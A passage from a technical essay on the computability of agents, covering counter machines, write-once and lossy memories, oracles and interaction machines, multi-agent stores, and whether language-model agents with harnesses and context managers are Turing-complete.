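Mathematicians still use the encoding to prove that problems are undecidable. *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) packs the registers of a universal machine into one counter and uses the other counter for intermediate results. *Most Properties are Undecidable for Transitive Tense Logics* (2026) states that reachability is undecidable even for some fixed two-counter machine and starting configuration, meaning that no algorithm can decide which other configurations the machine reaches.

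A machine can store its counters without writing anything. Minsky first described them as two blank tapes that the machine can't write on, each with a mark at one end and endless in the other direction. Each counter's value is the distance between the head and the mark. A finite read-only text is weak partly because the head can't move past the end of the text.

### Cells that the agent can write only once

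On punched cards and some optical discs, people can write in an empty place but can't change what they wrote. Hao Wang proved in 1957 that a Turing machine with a tape limited in this way is still universal. Whenever it needs to change something, it copies everything to a fresh part of the tape and makes the change in the copy.

The machine has to keep track of what it has copied without changing the original, so it leaves a blank cell after each symbol. Suppose it has stored 101 as 1·0·1·, where a dot is a blank, and wants to change the 0 to 1. It writes # to mark the start of the copy. Then it carries the symbols across one at a time, filling in the blank beside each one it has dealt with:

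1x0x1x#1·1·1·

The machine writes in each cell at most once, and each new copy of the tape has its own blank cells for the next change. Write-once memory is therefore enough, but writing only at the end of the tape isn't, because the machine has to go back and fill in the blank cells.

Zielenkiewicz and colleagues calculate that if the original computation takes T steps, one copy takes on the order of T² steps and the whole simulation on the order of T³. A thousand steps could become a billion. Minsky simplified the copying by using his two counters. Three marks on a tape can represent both counters as the distances between marks, so a universal machine never needs more than three marks on an otherwise blank tape, and only the marks and their spacing need copying. Wang also designed a very simple "B machine", which can mark a blank cell but never unmark it. *Wang's B machines are efficiently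 universal* (2013) proves that a B machine can simulate any Turing machine that never changes a 1 back to 0, in time proportional to the original's running time.

### Addresses of any length

A finite program can mention only finitely many cells by name. Indirect addressing removes this limit by keeping the address in memory. If a register R contains 5, the instruction "read the cell whose address is in R" fetches cell 5. After "add 1 to R", the same instruction fetches cell 6. Adding the instruction "subtract 1 from R" lets a fixed program move back and forth along a tape of any length. R must be able to hold addresses of any length, so it must be outside the finite control.

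*Computability of Agentic Systems* applies this to an agent with nested sub-tasks that can also retrieve its past results. Each result has a reference, a tag that identifies it. If there are only finitely many possible references, the agent remains a pushdown automaton, so retrieval adds no computing power. The agent becomes Turing-complete if the memory system can keep generating new references. The agent never handles a long reference, because the memory system computes the next one.

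To move right on the simulated tape, the agent starts a new sub-task, which gets the next reference, and retrieves the latest symbol stored under that reference. To move left, it finishes the sub-task and returns to the parent task. The stack holds the cells to the left of the head, and the references give access to the cells on the right.

Retrieval can also make an agent much faster. Suppose a task has 20 parts, and each part depends on the results of all the earlier ones. An agent with only a stack has to recompute earlier results each time it needs them, which takes at least 2¹⁹ = 524,288 operations in the paper's model. An agent that can look up old results has to check each of the 190 dependencies between parts only once, although each lookup takes longer as the history grows.

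### Unbounded memory that is neither a stack nor enough

Some kinds of unbounded memory are more flexible than a stack but still not enough for a Turing machine. Counters without a zero test are an example. The agent can add 1 to a counter, and can subtract 1 if the counter isn't zero, but it has no instruction that applies only when the counter is zero. These systems are equivalent to Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places and the number of tokens in each place is a counter.

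Without a zero test, any sequence of steps that is possible with some counter values is also possible with higher ones. An algorithm can therefore check reachability by working backwards from the target and keeping only the smallest counter values that are enough to reach it.

For example, suppose an agent has counters x and y, both starting at 0. In state "collect" it can add 1 to x or switch to "trade". In "trade" it can exchange two units of x for one of y, or use up two units of y to enter "done". To enter "done" directly from "trade", it needs at least (x, y) = (0, 2). If it makes one exchange first, it needs at least (2, 1), and if it makes two, (4, 0). A third exchange gives (6, 0), which we can ignore because (4, 0) is already enough. The agent can get 4 units of x in "collect", so it can reach "done" from (0, 0).

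This search always ends. In any infinite list of such pairs, some later pair is at least as large in both numbers as an earlier one, so the algorithm can't keep finding pairs it needs to add. The argument would fail with a zero test, because adding 1 to a counter could then block a step.

Determining whether exact counter values can be reached is harder, but also decidable. For two counters, *Forward Analysis and Model Checking for Trace Bounded WSTS* (2010) cites a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Adding zero tests makes the two-counter problem undecidable.

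Queues that can lose messages are another counterexample. In *Verifying Programs with Unreliable Channels*, Abdulla and Jonsson (1996) studied finite-state programs that communicate through unbounded queues that can lose any message. They gave algorithms for reachability and for safety properties of traces. Cécé, Finkel and Iyer (1996) reached the surprising conclusion that gives their paper its title, *Unreliable Channels Are Easier to Verify Than Perfect Channels*.

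Losing messages makes verification easier because extra messages never make a state unreachable. If an agent can reach a state with ab in its queue, it can also reach it with acb, since the c may be lost. We can therefore work backwards again and keep only the minimal queues that are enough. This search ends because of Higman's lemma, which implies that in any infinite list of words over a finite alphabet, we can get some earlier word by deleting letters from a later one. *On Reachability for Unidirectional Channel Systems Extended with Regular Tests* (2014) describes the lemma as fundamental to verifying these systems.

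But the search can take a very long time. *The Parametric Ordinal-Recursive Complexity of Post Embedding Problems* (2012) discusses a lower bound that grows faster than the Ackermann function, which outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

A lossy model can still be useful for checking an agent with a reliable queue. The model includes every run in which no message is lost, so if it can't reach a forbidden state, neither can the agent. If the model can reach one, the agent still might not be able to, because the run may depend on a lost message. We can do the same with counters by replacing each zero test with a free choice between its two outcomes.

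Other questions about these systems remain undecidable. Abdulla and Rabinovich (2003) note that progress properties, which require that something eventually happens, are undecidable for lossy queues. No algorithm can decide whether two Petri nets are bisimilar, meaning that each can match the other's options at every point. *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems* presents a proof by reduction from the halting problem for counter machines.

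### The two-question chart

The January 2026 paper by Koohestani and colleagues has a decision chart for classifying agents by their persistent memory. An agent whose memory has a fixed bound is equivalent to a finite automaton, and one that uses unbounded memory strictly as a stack is equivalent to a pushdown automaton. The chart classifies every other agent as Turing-complete.

That last step is wrong for counters without a zero test, for lossy queues and for an append-only log with a single head. In all three cases the memory is unbounded and isn't a stack, but reachability is decidable. A developer who followed the chart might give up on an automatic check that is possible in principle.

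The paper is inconsistent about a log that the agent never rereads. Its definition of a finite-state agent covers only information that can influence later decisions, so it excludes such a log. But the paper also says that an agent isn't finite-state if its architecture includes a persistent store that can grow. The definition is right, because a log that nobody reads can't affect what the agent does.

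Careless answers to the chart's questions could lead to more serious mistakes. Someone might answer that an agent with two stacks uses its memory as a stack, or that an agent with two cells has bounded memory, even though each cell can hold a number of any size. Both agents can simulate a Turing machine, but these answers would place them in classes with decidable reachability.

An agent's design often doesn't settle the answers either. ReAct is a common design in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and tool use. *Computability of Agentic Systems* classifies ReAct as a pushdown automaton, assuming a finite context and nested sub-tasks. Koohestani and colleagues, in their October paper, classify it as Turing-complete, assuming an unlimited scratchpad that the agent can freely read and write. Both classifications follow from their assumptions, so a developer has to check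 which assumptions a particular program satisfies.

A better chart would label an agent Turing-complete only if its memory can reliably simulate a tape or something equivalent, such as a queue or two counters with zero tests. It would label reachability decidable only if there is an argument for it, such as one based on a finite set of tables or on an ordering in which a larger state can do everything a smaller one can. It would leave other agents unclassified.

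The table below applies to a given agent with a given starting store.

| Access rule | Computing power | Is reachability of a given control state decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded log, never reread | Finite automaton | Yes |
| Read-only text, head moves both ways | Finite automaton | Yes |
| Append-only log, one head for reading and writing | Finite automaton if all input is there at the start; otherwise more, but less than a Turing machine | Yes |
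| Fixed-length addresses and fixed-size cells | Finite automaton | Yes |
| One counter with a zero test | Less than one stack | Yes |
| One stack | Pushdown automaton | Yes |
| Tape limited to a fixed multiple of the input | Linear bounded automaton | Yes for a given input; no for the question whether any input leads there |
| Counters without a zero test | Petri net | Yes |
| Queue that may lose messages | Less than a Turing machine | Yes, but at enormous cost |
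| Two stacks | Turing machine | No |
| One reliable queue, or an append-only log with a bookmark | Turing machine | No |
| Two counters with zero tests | Turing machine, if the input and output are encoded | No |
| Write-once cells, in any order, with rereading | Turing machine | No |
| Random access with addresses of any length | Turing machine | No |

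## Does it matter that an agent acts in a world, uses chance or works with other agents?

The Turing machine that simulated an agent had all the agent's observations on a tape from the start. A real agent gets its observations from a world, which may react to its actions, behave randomly or contain other agents.

### A world that a program can compute

Suppose a computable rule determines each observation from the earlier observations and actions. We can give the simulating machine an extra tape for the world. After each action, the machine runs the world's rule to get the next observation, then computes the agent's next turn as before. If the agent plays against a chess program, for example, the machine alternates between running the agent and running the program. The agent and world together form one Turing machine, although turns may now take longer and longer because the world's rule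 may have to process a growing history.

The combined machine can be hard to predict even if the agent is trivial. Suppose an agent with no store waits for a lamp to light and then stops. If the world runs a Turing machine and lights the lamp when that machine halts, the agent stops if and only if the machine halts. Predicting whether the agent stops is then as hard as predicting whether the machine halts, and we couldn't see this difficulty by inspecting only the agent's table.

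### A world that supplies answers

Now suppose the agent can send the world a number i and receive the correct answer to whether the i-th Turing machine halts on a blank tape. By repeating that answer, the agent solves a problem that no Turing machine can solve. Turing introduced such a source of answers in 1939 and called it an oracle. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) recount in *Are there new models of computation?* that he said little about how an oracle works except that it "cannot be a machine".

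Agents with an oracle have their own halting problem. Turing outlined a proof that no machine with a given oracle can decide which machines with the same oracle halt. The usual argument for ordinary machines still works, because a machine with an oracle can simulate another by passing its queries to the oracle. A stronger oracle could decide which of these machines halt, but no agent using it could decide which agents with that stronger oracle halt.

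An endless stream of bits that the agent receives without asking can also serve as an oracle if no algorithm can compute the stream, since the agent can get the n-th bit by waiting for it. If some algorithm can compute the stream, a Turing machine can generate the bits itself, so the stream adds no computing power.

No finite trace can show that a world contains an oracle, because a program could produce the same trace from a table of the oracle's replies. The oracle also makes no difference when we ask whether *any* observations could lead an agent to delete a file. A run that ends in deletion contains finitely many observations, so if such a run exists, a search through all finite sequences of observations will find it. The rule that generates the world's observations matters when we ask what the agent will do in one particular world.

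### Is interaction more than computation?

Wegner (1996), in *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, added input and output actions to Turing machines and claimed that the resulting "interaction machines" were not reducible to Turing machines. His formal argument was that no finite tape can represent the input, because an adversary can always extend the input. One of his examples was driving home from work, where an algorithm that takes no input during the drive can't respond to traffic.

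Dina Goldin, who worked with Wegner, formalized the idea as the persistent Turing machine, which reads an input, carries out an ordinary computation, writes an output and then waits for the next input, keeping the contents of its work tape. Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, lists intelligent agents among the systems these machines model. A persistent Turing machine is almost the agent defined at the start, with silent steps between observing and acting. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004) proves that these machines become less expressive if they lose their work tape between inputs. For example, a persistent machine can respond to each "tick" with the number of ticks so far, while one that loses its tape must give the same response every time.

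Cockshott and Michaelson reject the claim that persistent Turing machines are a new kind of computation. An ordinary Turing machine can have separate tapes for input, output and work. If every jump to its halting state is replaced with a jump back to its start state, it will read the next input with its work tape intact. A persistent Turing machine is therefore an ordinary one running a program that doesn't halt.

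They also describe recording every keystroke a computer receives and feeding the recording to an identical computer, which then goes through the same states and gives the same outputs. This argument is less convincing, because nobody can make the recording until the conversation is over. A commenter on *Principles of Problem Solving* (2006), a Computational Complexity blog post criticizing Wegner and Goldin, compared interaction to cross-examining a witness. A lawyer who hears each answer before choosing the next question can do more than one who must write 20 questions beforehand.

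That is true, but the first lawyer's method can still be an algorithm. If the lawyer asks 20 yes-or-no questions, the method is a tree of 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible questions, which a short program might generate in full. In general, a deterministic interactive machine has a rule that gives its next action for every finite history, and a Turing machine can compute that rule one exchange at a time. The rule already covers every extension of the input that Wegner's adversary can make.

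In the comments on the post, Goldin asked how critics could call the same work both trivial and completely wrong. I think they were responding to different claims. It is easy to see that Turing's 1936 machine takes no input during a calculation, but it is false that a persistent machine can compute a function that no Turing machine can. The rest of the dispute is largely about whether "computation" means finding the values of a function or also covers an ongoing exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Turing's thesis as a claim about the values of functions, so a model of exchanges doesn't refute it.

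Some of the claims go beyond definitions, though. Wegner concluded from a chess example that a device that only copies its input has richer behaviour than a Turing machine, but the example doesn't support this. In it, someone who knows no chess plays two masters at once and can win half the games by copying each master's moves on the other's board. A device that does this needs to remember only one move at a time, so it is a finite automaton, and all the chess skill comes from the masters. By the same standard, a telephone line would be more powerful than any computer because it relays what people say.

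*Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines* (2012) makes the much stronger claim that interaction machines can accept arbitrary languages. We can number all the machines that have finite descriptions, but there are too many languages to number, so most languages have no such machine that accepts them. A machine that accepted one of these languages would have to get the missing information from an outside source, such as an oracle, or from infinitely many components.

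Cockshott and Michaelson propose a reasonable test for claims that a model surpasses Turing machines. The model should solve some problem that Turing machines can't, and it should be possible to build. Whether nature contains a usable oracle is a question for physics. Traffic isn't evidence of one, because it can be unpredictable to the driver without being uncomputable.

They concede that input makes a practical difference. Suppose a computer has a blank disk, a startup chip holding 2¹⁹ bits (64 kilobytes) and no input. Those 64 kilobytes determine everything it writes to the disk, however much it writes. A computer that receives input can acquire information that its program never contained, so someone who knows only the program can't predict what it will do.

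### Random bits

A fair coin produces an endless stream of bits that no program can predict. *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) investigated whether this makes it an oracle. The paper considered the set of symbols that a machine eventually prints when it is given independent random bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. Without random bits, machines can print exactly the recognizable sets.

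Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, sets out two definitions of printing a set S with random bits. Under the stricter one, the machine must print exactly S with some probability above zero. Under the looser one, S consists of the symbols that each have a probability above ½ of being printed. The two definitions allow the same sets. If the probability that a random bit is 1 is a computable number, such as ½, all these sets are recognizable without random bits.

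Under the looser definition, an ordinary machine can produce the same output without a coin. For each length 1, 2, 3 and so on, it adds up the probabilities of the bit strings that lead the random machine to print x, and it prints x once the total for a length exceeds ½. Suppose the random machine prints "zero" when it first receives a 0 from a fair coin. The total is ½ for one bit and ¾ for two, so the ordinary machine prints "zero" at length 2.

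Under the stricter definition, the random machine might print exactly S with a probability of only one in a million. Probability theory guarantees that some finite opening sequence of random bits raises this probability above ½. We can build that opening into the ordinary machine and have it count only the bit sequences that begin that way. Each member of S is then printed with a probability above ½, and anything else with a probability below ½. The ordinary machine therefore exists, even though we may not know which opening to build into it.

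The ordinary machine's program doesn't have to be much longer. Shekhovtsov and Zakharov (2023), in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, prove that if a random program prints exactly the set S with probability 2⁻ᵏ, some deterministic program of about 2k bits prints S, ignoring logarithmic terms. The previous bound for infinite sets was about 3k bits.

A fair coin flipped forever produces an uncomputable sequence with probability 1, which is why Phillips objects that the 1956 result looks like nonsense. However, the coin produces a different sequence each time, and the probability of getting any particular one is zero. An agent that copies coin flips into a file forever will almost certainly write something that no Turing machine could write, but nobody can use this to answer a chosen question, such as which machines halt.

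A coin whose bias p is an uncomputable number is different because every long run of flips reveals the same p. In one of the 1956 examples, the machine estimates the first binary digit of p from 100 flips, the second from 10,000 and the third from a million. If 56 of the first 100 flips are ones, the estimate is 0.56, or 0.1000111… in binary, so the first digit is 1. This fixed schedule can go wrong if p is very close to a value where a digit changes. An agent can avoid this by flipping until its margin of error settles the digit. If it uses a stricter margin for each new digit, it will probably never make a mistake. It can then list the digits of p, which no ordinary machine can do.

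Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, but a coin with an uncomputable bias would be an oracle only if that bias stayed exactly the same forever. Cockshott and Michaelson calculate that quantum mechanics limits a one-kilogram slider on a one-metre rail to storing a number with about 70 binary digits. A physical coin's bias probably has some such limit too, and a finite table can hold 70 digits.

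### The world as a store

The store can be outside the agent. Imagine a robot with a finite control and no memory of its own, in a corridor that has a wall at one end and goes on forever in the other direction. The corridor contains a red stone and a blue stone. The robot sees only the spot where it stands and can carry one stone at a time.

Each stone's distance from the wall is a counter. To add 1 to the red counter, the robot walks to the wall, turns round, walks until it finds the red stone, and moves the stone one step further out. To subtract 1, it moves the stone one step back. The counter is zero if the stone is at the wall. Since two counters with zero tests can simulate any Turing machine, so can the robot, given suitably encoded input. In a corridor of fixed length, the robot and the stones together would be only a finite automaton.

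In their October paper, Koohestani and colleagues give a voice-commanded robot as an example of a finite-state agent, and say that standard methods can decide which states it will reach. This works if we assume the world can supply any sequence of observations. If no sequence leads the robot's control to a forbidden state, the robot is safe in every world. If some sequence does, the robot's safety depends on whether that sequence can occur in its actual world, and no algorithm can decide this for every robot with stones in an endless corridor.

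In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) studied how much the world can reduce the memory an agent needs. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier, different one. For example, a reader who sees a folded page knows that it was once unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, we can drop at least one observation from it without losing information about the next observation.

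They then trained simple agents by trial and error to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable numbers per action and the shortest path visible on the floor collected more reward than one with 64 and no path. The experimenters drew that path, so it is closer to a set of directions than to a memory. Another of their experiments, in which the agent leaves a path as it moves, is a better test of external memory, and Martin and colleagues report that this trail is enough to produce the effect. The grid is finite, so these agents are still finite automata, but they show that a learning agent can come to rely on marks in its surroundings without anyone designing it to.

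### Groups of agents

A group of finite-state agents that take turns is one large finite automaton, provided that messages can't accumulate without limit between them. The group's state is the list of its members' states, so ten agents with eight states each have 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 joint states. Adding a finite-state scheduler to choose who acts next keeps the total finite. An unbounded message queue would break this equivalence because it would itself serve as unbounded memory.

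The number of agents must also be fixed. If the group can keep adding agents, each new one can hold one tape cell and exchange messages with its neighbours, so the group can simulate a Turing machine without a shared store.

A similar result does not hold for agents with one stack each, although Koohestani and colleagues say in their January paper that a group of them is still equivalent to a pushdown automaton. If two such agents can exchange even small messages, they can simulate a Turing machine, like the two planners in the previous section. Even if they can't communicate, they can jointly behave in ways that a pushdown automaton can't reproduce. Suppose one agent performs some a's and then equally many b's, while the other performs some c's and then equally many d's. Their joint traces include runs of the form a…c…b…d. A single stack can't check these, because its record of the a's is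 beneath its record of the c's when the b's begin.

A group of finite-state agents is Turing-complete if they share a store that they can read, rewrite and extend without limit. One agent could do all the work while the others waited, but they can also divide it. For example, four agents could run the four-state adding machine from the first section, with each agent holding one row of its table. A mark in the store shows which cell the machine is scanning and which agent's turn it is. That agent looks up the scanned symbol in its row, writes the new symbol, and moves the mark to the neighbouring cell, changing it to name the next agent. The group can't compute more than a Turing machine, because one machine can simulate all the agents in turn, or try every possible order if the order isn't fixed.

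Koohestani and colleagues assume either that reads and writes are atomic, meaning that no other agent can act partway through, or that a scheduler lets only one agent act at a time. Without such a rule, agents can overwrite each other's work. Suppose two agents each try to add one to the binary number 1011 (eleven). Both read 1011, calculate 1100 and write it, so the store contains twelve instead of thirteen. If reading and writing back form a single atomic step, the second agent reads 1100 and writes 1101.

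The four adding agents need atomicity only for each read or write of a single cell, because no agent except the one named by the mark may change anything, and that agent names its successor after making its other changes. Every agent must also keep getting chances to act, or the computation will stall when the mark names an agent that never acts.

Someone still has to place the first mark, and Cockshott and Michaelson show why identical agents may be unable to decide among themselves who does. In their example, two processes each offer to send the other a message and are also willing to receive one. If both follow the same rule at the same moment, either both accept the other's offer, which makes their choices incompatible, or both wait forever for a reply. An arbiter that sees both offers can choose between them, but this makes that part of the work sequential.

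The order in which agents act is also a kind of input. If two agents repeatedly race to write to the same cell, the list of winners is a stream of bits. A computable list adds no computing power, but an uncomputable one could serve as an oracle, even if every agent follows a finite table.

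## Do agents built on language models meet the conditions?

The proof requires a finite control that applies its rule correctly at every step, a memory that returns exactly what the agent wrote and can always grow, and enough time. In an agent built on a language model, the model serves as the control and ordinary software provides the memory.

### The model on its own

A language model takes text as input and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its context window is the maximum length of that input, say N tokens. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same text always leads to the same next token.

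When a text is too long for the context window, the simplest remedy is to drop the oldest tokens. The model is then a finite automaton of the kind described in the first section, with one state for each possible sequence of tokens in the window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, it has about 10^19,247 states.

The model also has fixed precision, meaning it stores each number in its calculations with a fixed number of digits. This doesn't affect the argument above, because a window of fixed length already has finitely many possible contents. But fixed precision would still limit the model if the window could grow. Qiao and colleagues prove that a transformer with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it can attend to the whole text and write out its reasoning first.

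The proof uses inputs with a repeated part, such as 1+1+1+…+1. A transformer represents the distance between two tokens with angles, and once the angles are rounded, they repeat after some number of positions C. Beyond a certain length, adding C more copies of "+1" doesn't change the result of any layer. The extra copies either get no attention or push the total attention score past the largest number the model can represent, in which case all the attention weights in that part of the model become zero. The transformer therefore produces the same reasoning and the same answer with or without the extra copies, although the correct answers differ by C. The details depend on the paper's rounding rules, but any such rules would have to handle sums that grow without limit.

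Unlimited precision might not help much either. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token in a text of n tokens changes the transformer's final output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the transformer can't keep a fixed margin of confidence between the answers to two long expressions that differ in a single sign. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete if it needed no such margin.

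### What surrounds the model

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the software around the model. The harness builds each prompt, processes the answer, calls tools, keeps track of the agent's state and starts the next round without waiting for a person.

*Neural Paging* matches these parts to those of a Turing machine. The model is the finite control, the context window is the stretch of tape under the head, and the external memory is the whole tape. The component that chooses which part of the memory to load into the window moves the head. On this view, the harness supplies the tape and moves the head, so an agent's computing power depends on what its harness can do.

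### Checking 29 prompts

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, gave the first construction with an existing model and unchanged weights. The model was Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its store was an associative memory, a dictionary that keeps a value under each name. The names "0", "1", "2" and so on hold the tape cells, "i" holds the head's position, and "op" holds the next prompt. The harness repeats five steps:

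1. It takes the prompt stored under "op" and stops if this is the word "halt".
2. It fills in the symbol from the cell whose number is stored under "i".
3. It sends the prompt to the model.
4. It searches the answer for assignments, using simple pattern matching.
5. It carries out those assignments in the dictionary.

It simulates U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt, which starts with a fixed set of worked examples. In state A, for instance, the machine moves right whatever it reads, but it switches to state B on a 0 and stays in A on a 1. The prompt for A gives the assignments for a 0, followed by a condition that replaces them if the symbol is 1. Suppose "i" is 42 and cell 42 contains 0. The model must evaluate the condition as false and repeat the first set of assignments. The harness then writes 0 in cell 42, changes "i"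 to 43 and puts the prompt for B under "op".

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with greedy decoding, and the model's output was correct for every one.

Those 29 checks cover runs of any length, because the model receives one of the same 29 prompts however long the tape gets. The number 42 never appears in the prompt, because the model only writes an instruction to add 1 to "i" and the harness does the addition. An induction like the one for the first construction then shows that the agent matches U₁₅,₂ at every step. This requires the model to give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt.

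The result was hard to obtain. Some other models failed. Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", so his prompts use a default and a single condition. A universal machine with only six states but four symbols would have needed three conditions per state, and Schuurmans couldn't make that work without adding states.

### A text that goes round in a circle

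In the 2023 construction, the harness finds the right cell and keeps track of the head. Schuurmans and colleagues considered this a weakness in their 2024 paper because it leaves less of the computation to the model. They replaced the dictionary and pattern matching with the string system described earlier, called a Lag system, which Hao Wang introduced in 1963. It reads the first two symbols, deletes one and adds to the end of the string, and the model chooses what to add.

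If the model always outputs the first symbol unchanged, the string rotates like a circular queue. In a simulation of a Turing machine, each symbol combines a tape symbol, a message and, if the head is at that position, a control state. The model can change these as the symbol passes through.

Moving the head left is easy because the model receives the symbol at the front together with its right-hand neighbour. If the neighbour has the head, the model passes the head to the front symbol. When the old head position reaches the front, the model removes the head from it.

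Moving the head right is much harder, since a symbol never gets information directly from its left. The old head position has to send a message left around the circle to reach its right-hand neighbour, and the symbols along the way don't have enough information to identify the intended recipient. The construction solves this with two signals that travel left at different speeds. The fast one goes all the way round while the slow one moves a single place. When the slow signal reaches the neighbour, the old head position detects it there and sends out a last signal. The neighbour still holds the slow signal when the last one arrives, and the combination makes it the new head position.

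With a string of 100 symbols, moving the machine's head one place to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and moving it one place to the right takes 100 × 99² + 101 = 980,201 calls. The 2023 construction takes one call to move the head in either direction.

The Lag system for U₁₅,₂ has 262 symbols, and only 2,027 of the 262² = 68,644 possible pairs need a rule. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote one system prompt, a fixed instruction sent with every call, for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. With greedy decoding, the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. As with the 29 prompts, this finite check covers runs of any length.

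The paper calls the model "unaided", which is an overstatement. Something outside the model has to store a string longer than the window, feed the model the front of it and append the model's output to the end. Ordinary text generation instead puts each new token directly after the text the model has just read. The 2024 harness is very small, but without it the model is a finite automaton.

### One system or a family of systems

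Many papers claim that transformers are Turing-complete without any harness. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, examined 14 papers that make this claim or simulate Turing machines with transformers. All 14 let the context window grow with the input, the computation or the memory it needs, and only two keep the precision constant. These papers are therefore about a family of models, with bigger ones for longer inputs, whereas an actual agent uses one model for every input.

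Cui and colleagues compare such a family to Boolean circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so adding binary numbers of every length takes infinitely many circuits, and nobody would call any one of them a universal computer. We would add that if we may choose a different model for each length n without saying how to find it, the family could solve the halting problem by lookup, like the agent with infinitely many control states. Published constructions avoid this by giving a procedure for building each model, but the program that carries out the procedure is then part of the system and does some of its computing.

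An agent's memory can count as unbounded even though every real disk is finite, because adding a disk can leave the model and harness unchanged, just as adding tape leaves a Turing machine's table unchanged. The context window can't count as unbounded, because lengthening it changes the function the model computes, which is like giving the machine a new table.

### How an agent manages its context

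Cui and colleagues describe an agent as a fixed model, a fixed rule for picking tokens and a fixed context manager, which is the part of the harness that decides what goes into the context window. They then compare agents that use the same model with different context managers.

Suppose the context manager summarises. Whenever the window is nearly full, the model replaces its contents with a short summary and then continues with the unread input. The summary is then the agent's only record of the earlier text. A machine can simulate this by reading the input once from left to right, using a work tape that holds at most one window and some scratch space. This takes constant space, so the agent is a finite automaton.

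An agent that keeps only a short summary of what it has read can't always check whether two long strings are the same. A summary of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 15,600 bits. If the first string can be any string of 16,000 bits, at least two different first strings must lead to the same summary. The agent will then give the same answer for both, even when the second string matches only one of them. A better model can't avoid this. For the same reason, no agent that relies only on such summaries can recognize palindromes of every length or check the addition of arbitrarily long binary numbers.

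If the context manager reads from the front of the text and appends one token to the end at each step, as in the Lag system, the text never gets longer. The agent is then equivalent to a linear bounded automaton, which is a Turing machine working in linear space. Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer with a window of only two tokens is enough for this equivalence. They first show that a transformer can implement any table that maps two tokens to one, then use the 2024 construction.

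The term "sliding window" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. One kind of window moves through the text from the front and eventually returns to all of the text. The more familiar kind stays at the end, and any text that falls out of it is permanently lost.

| How the harness manages the context | What the agent can still use | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the latest N tokens | One window | Finite automaton |
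| Summarises when the window is full | One window, including a summary | Finite automaton |
| Reads from the front, appends one token per step | A text as long as the input | Turing machine in linear space |
| Reads from the front, appends up to two tokens per step | A text that can grow | Turing machine |
| Reads and writes an external memory | A memory that can grow | Turing machine |

The last two rows list what is possible with a suitable model. The first two apply to every model.

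Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have commands that summarise earlier context, but they can also edit files, which keep the details that a summary leaves out. The summary commands therefore don't put these assistants in the second row. Cui and colleagues add that an agent whose harness can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model it uses.

### Finding the right note

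The proof in *Neural Paging* requires the agent to fetch a block of external memory by its exact address. The paper warns that this differs from approximate semantic search, which returns the passages most similar in meaning to a query. Many agents search their notes the second way. If such an agent asks for cell 41 and gets cell 14, it reads the wrong symbol, and its simulation of the Turing machine fails from then on.

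*Neural Paging* is mainly about which blocks to keep in the context window, a problem that operating systems face when they move data between fast memory and disk. The paper tests several rules, without a language model, on artificial sequences of 5,000 requests for 64 blocks, with room for eight blocks at a time. The common rule of dropping the least recently used block misses 22.6% of requests, and a rule given all future requests in advance still misses 12.1%.

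In an operating system, a miss only delays the program, which has requested a specific page and waits until it arrives. A language model that needs a missing note may not retrieve it, and may instead continue without it and give a wrong answer. A bad choice of what to keep can therefore affect the agent's results as well as its speed. An agent can avoid this by following a fixed procedure that always specifies the next block, as a simulation of a Turing machine does.

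### How fixed precision copes with a growing memory

Qiao and colleagues build agents from two transformers and four tools, with growing memory but fixed precision. In their Theorem 5.1, for a machine with |Q| states, both transformers have constant depth and use on the order of log |Q| attention heads and digits of precision, regardless of the input. Each tool takes time proportional to the length of the text it handles.

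The memory holds the tape, with the current state in markers just before the scanned symbol. In the earlier example of adding one to 1011, it starts like this:

1 0 1 ⟨carry⟩ 1

A search tool finds the markers and cuts out the state and the symbols on either side, "1 ⟨carry⟩ 1". One transformer turns this into "⟨carry⟩ 1 0", and a replacement tool puts it back:

1 0 ⟨carry⟩ 1 0

This transformer can handle a tape of any length because its input stays short. The other transformer, which checks whether to stop, receives the whole memory. Fixed precision is still enough because it only has to detect a special halting code. Tokens that match the code get a much higher attention score than the rest, and with six decimal places the weight of every other token rounds to exactly zero. This rounding, which made long sums impossible for a single transformer, keeps even a million extra tape symbols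 from diluting the signal.

The theorem fixes the precision but not the window, so this agent doesn't meet Cui and colleagues' standard for a fixed system.

A small fix is to run the search tool first and give both transformers only the piece it cuts out. This works because the halting code is always between the markers. For a machine with 16 states, that piece is eight tokens long: four for the state, two markers and two tape symbols. Both transformers then have a fixed window, and only the search and replacement tools have to handle the growing memory.

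### How much of the work do the tools do?

| Construction | Work outside the model | Work for the model | Calls per machine step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans, 2023 | Finds the cell, moves the head, carries out assignments | Picks one of two sets of assignments | 1 |
| Schuurmans and colleagues, 2024 | Supplies the front of the string, appends the answer | Applies one of 2,027 rules | 2n to the left, about n³ to the right |
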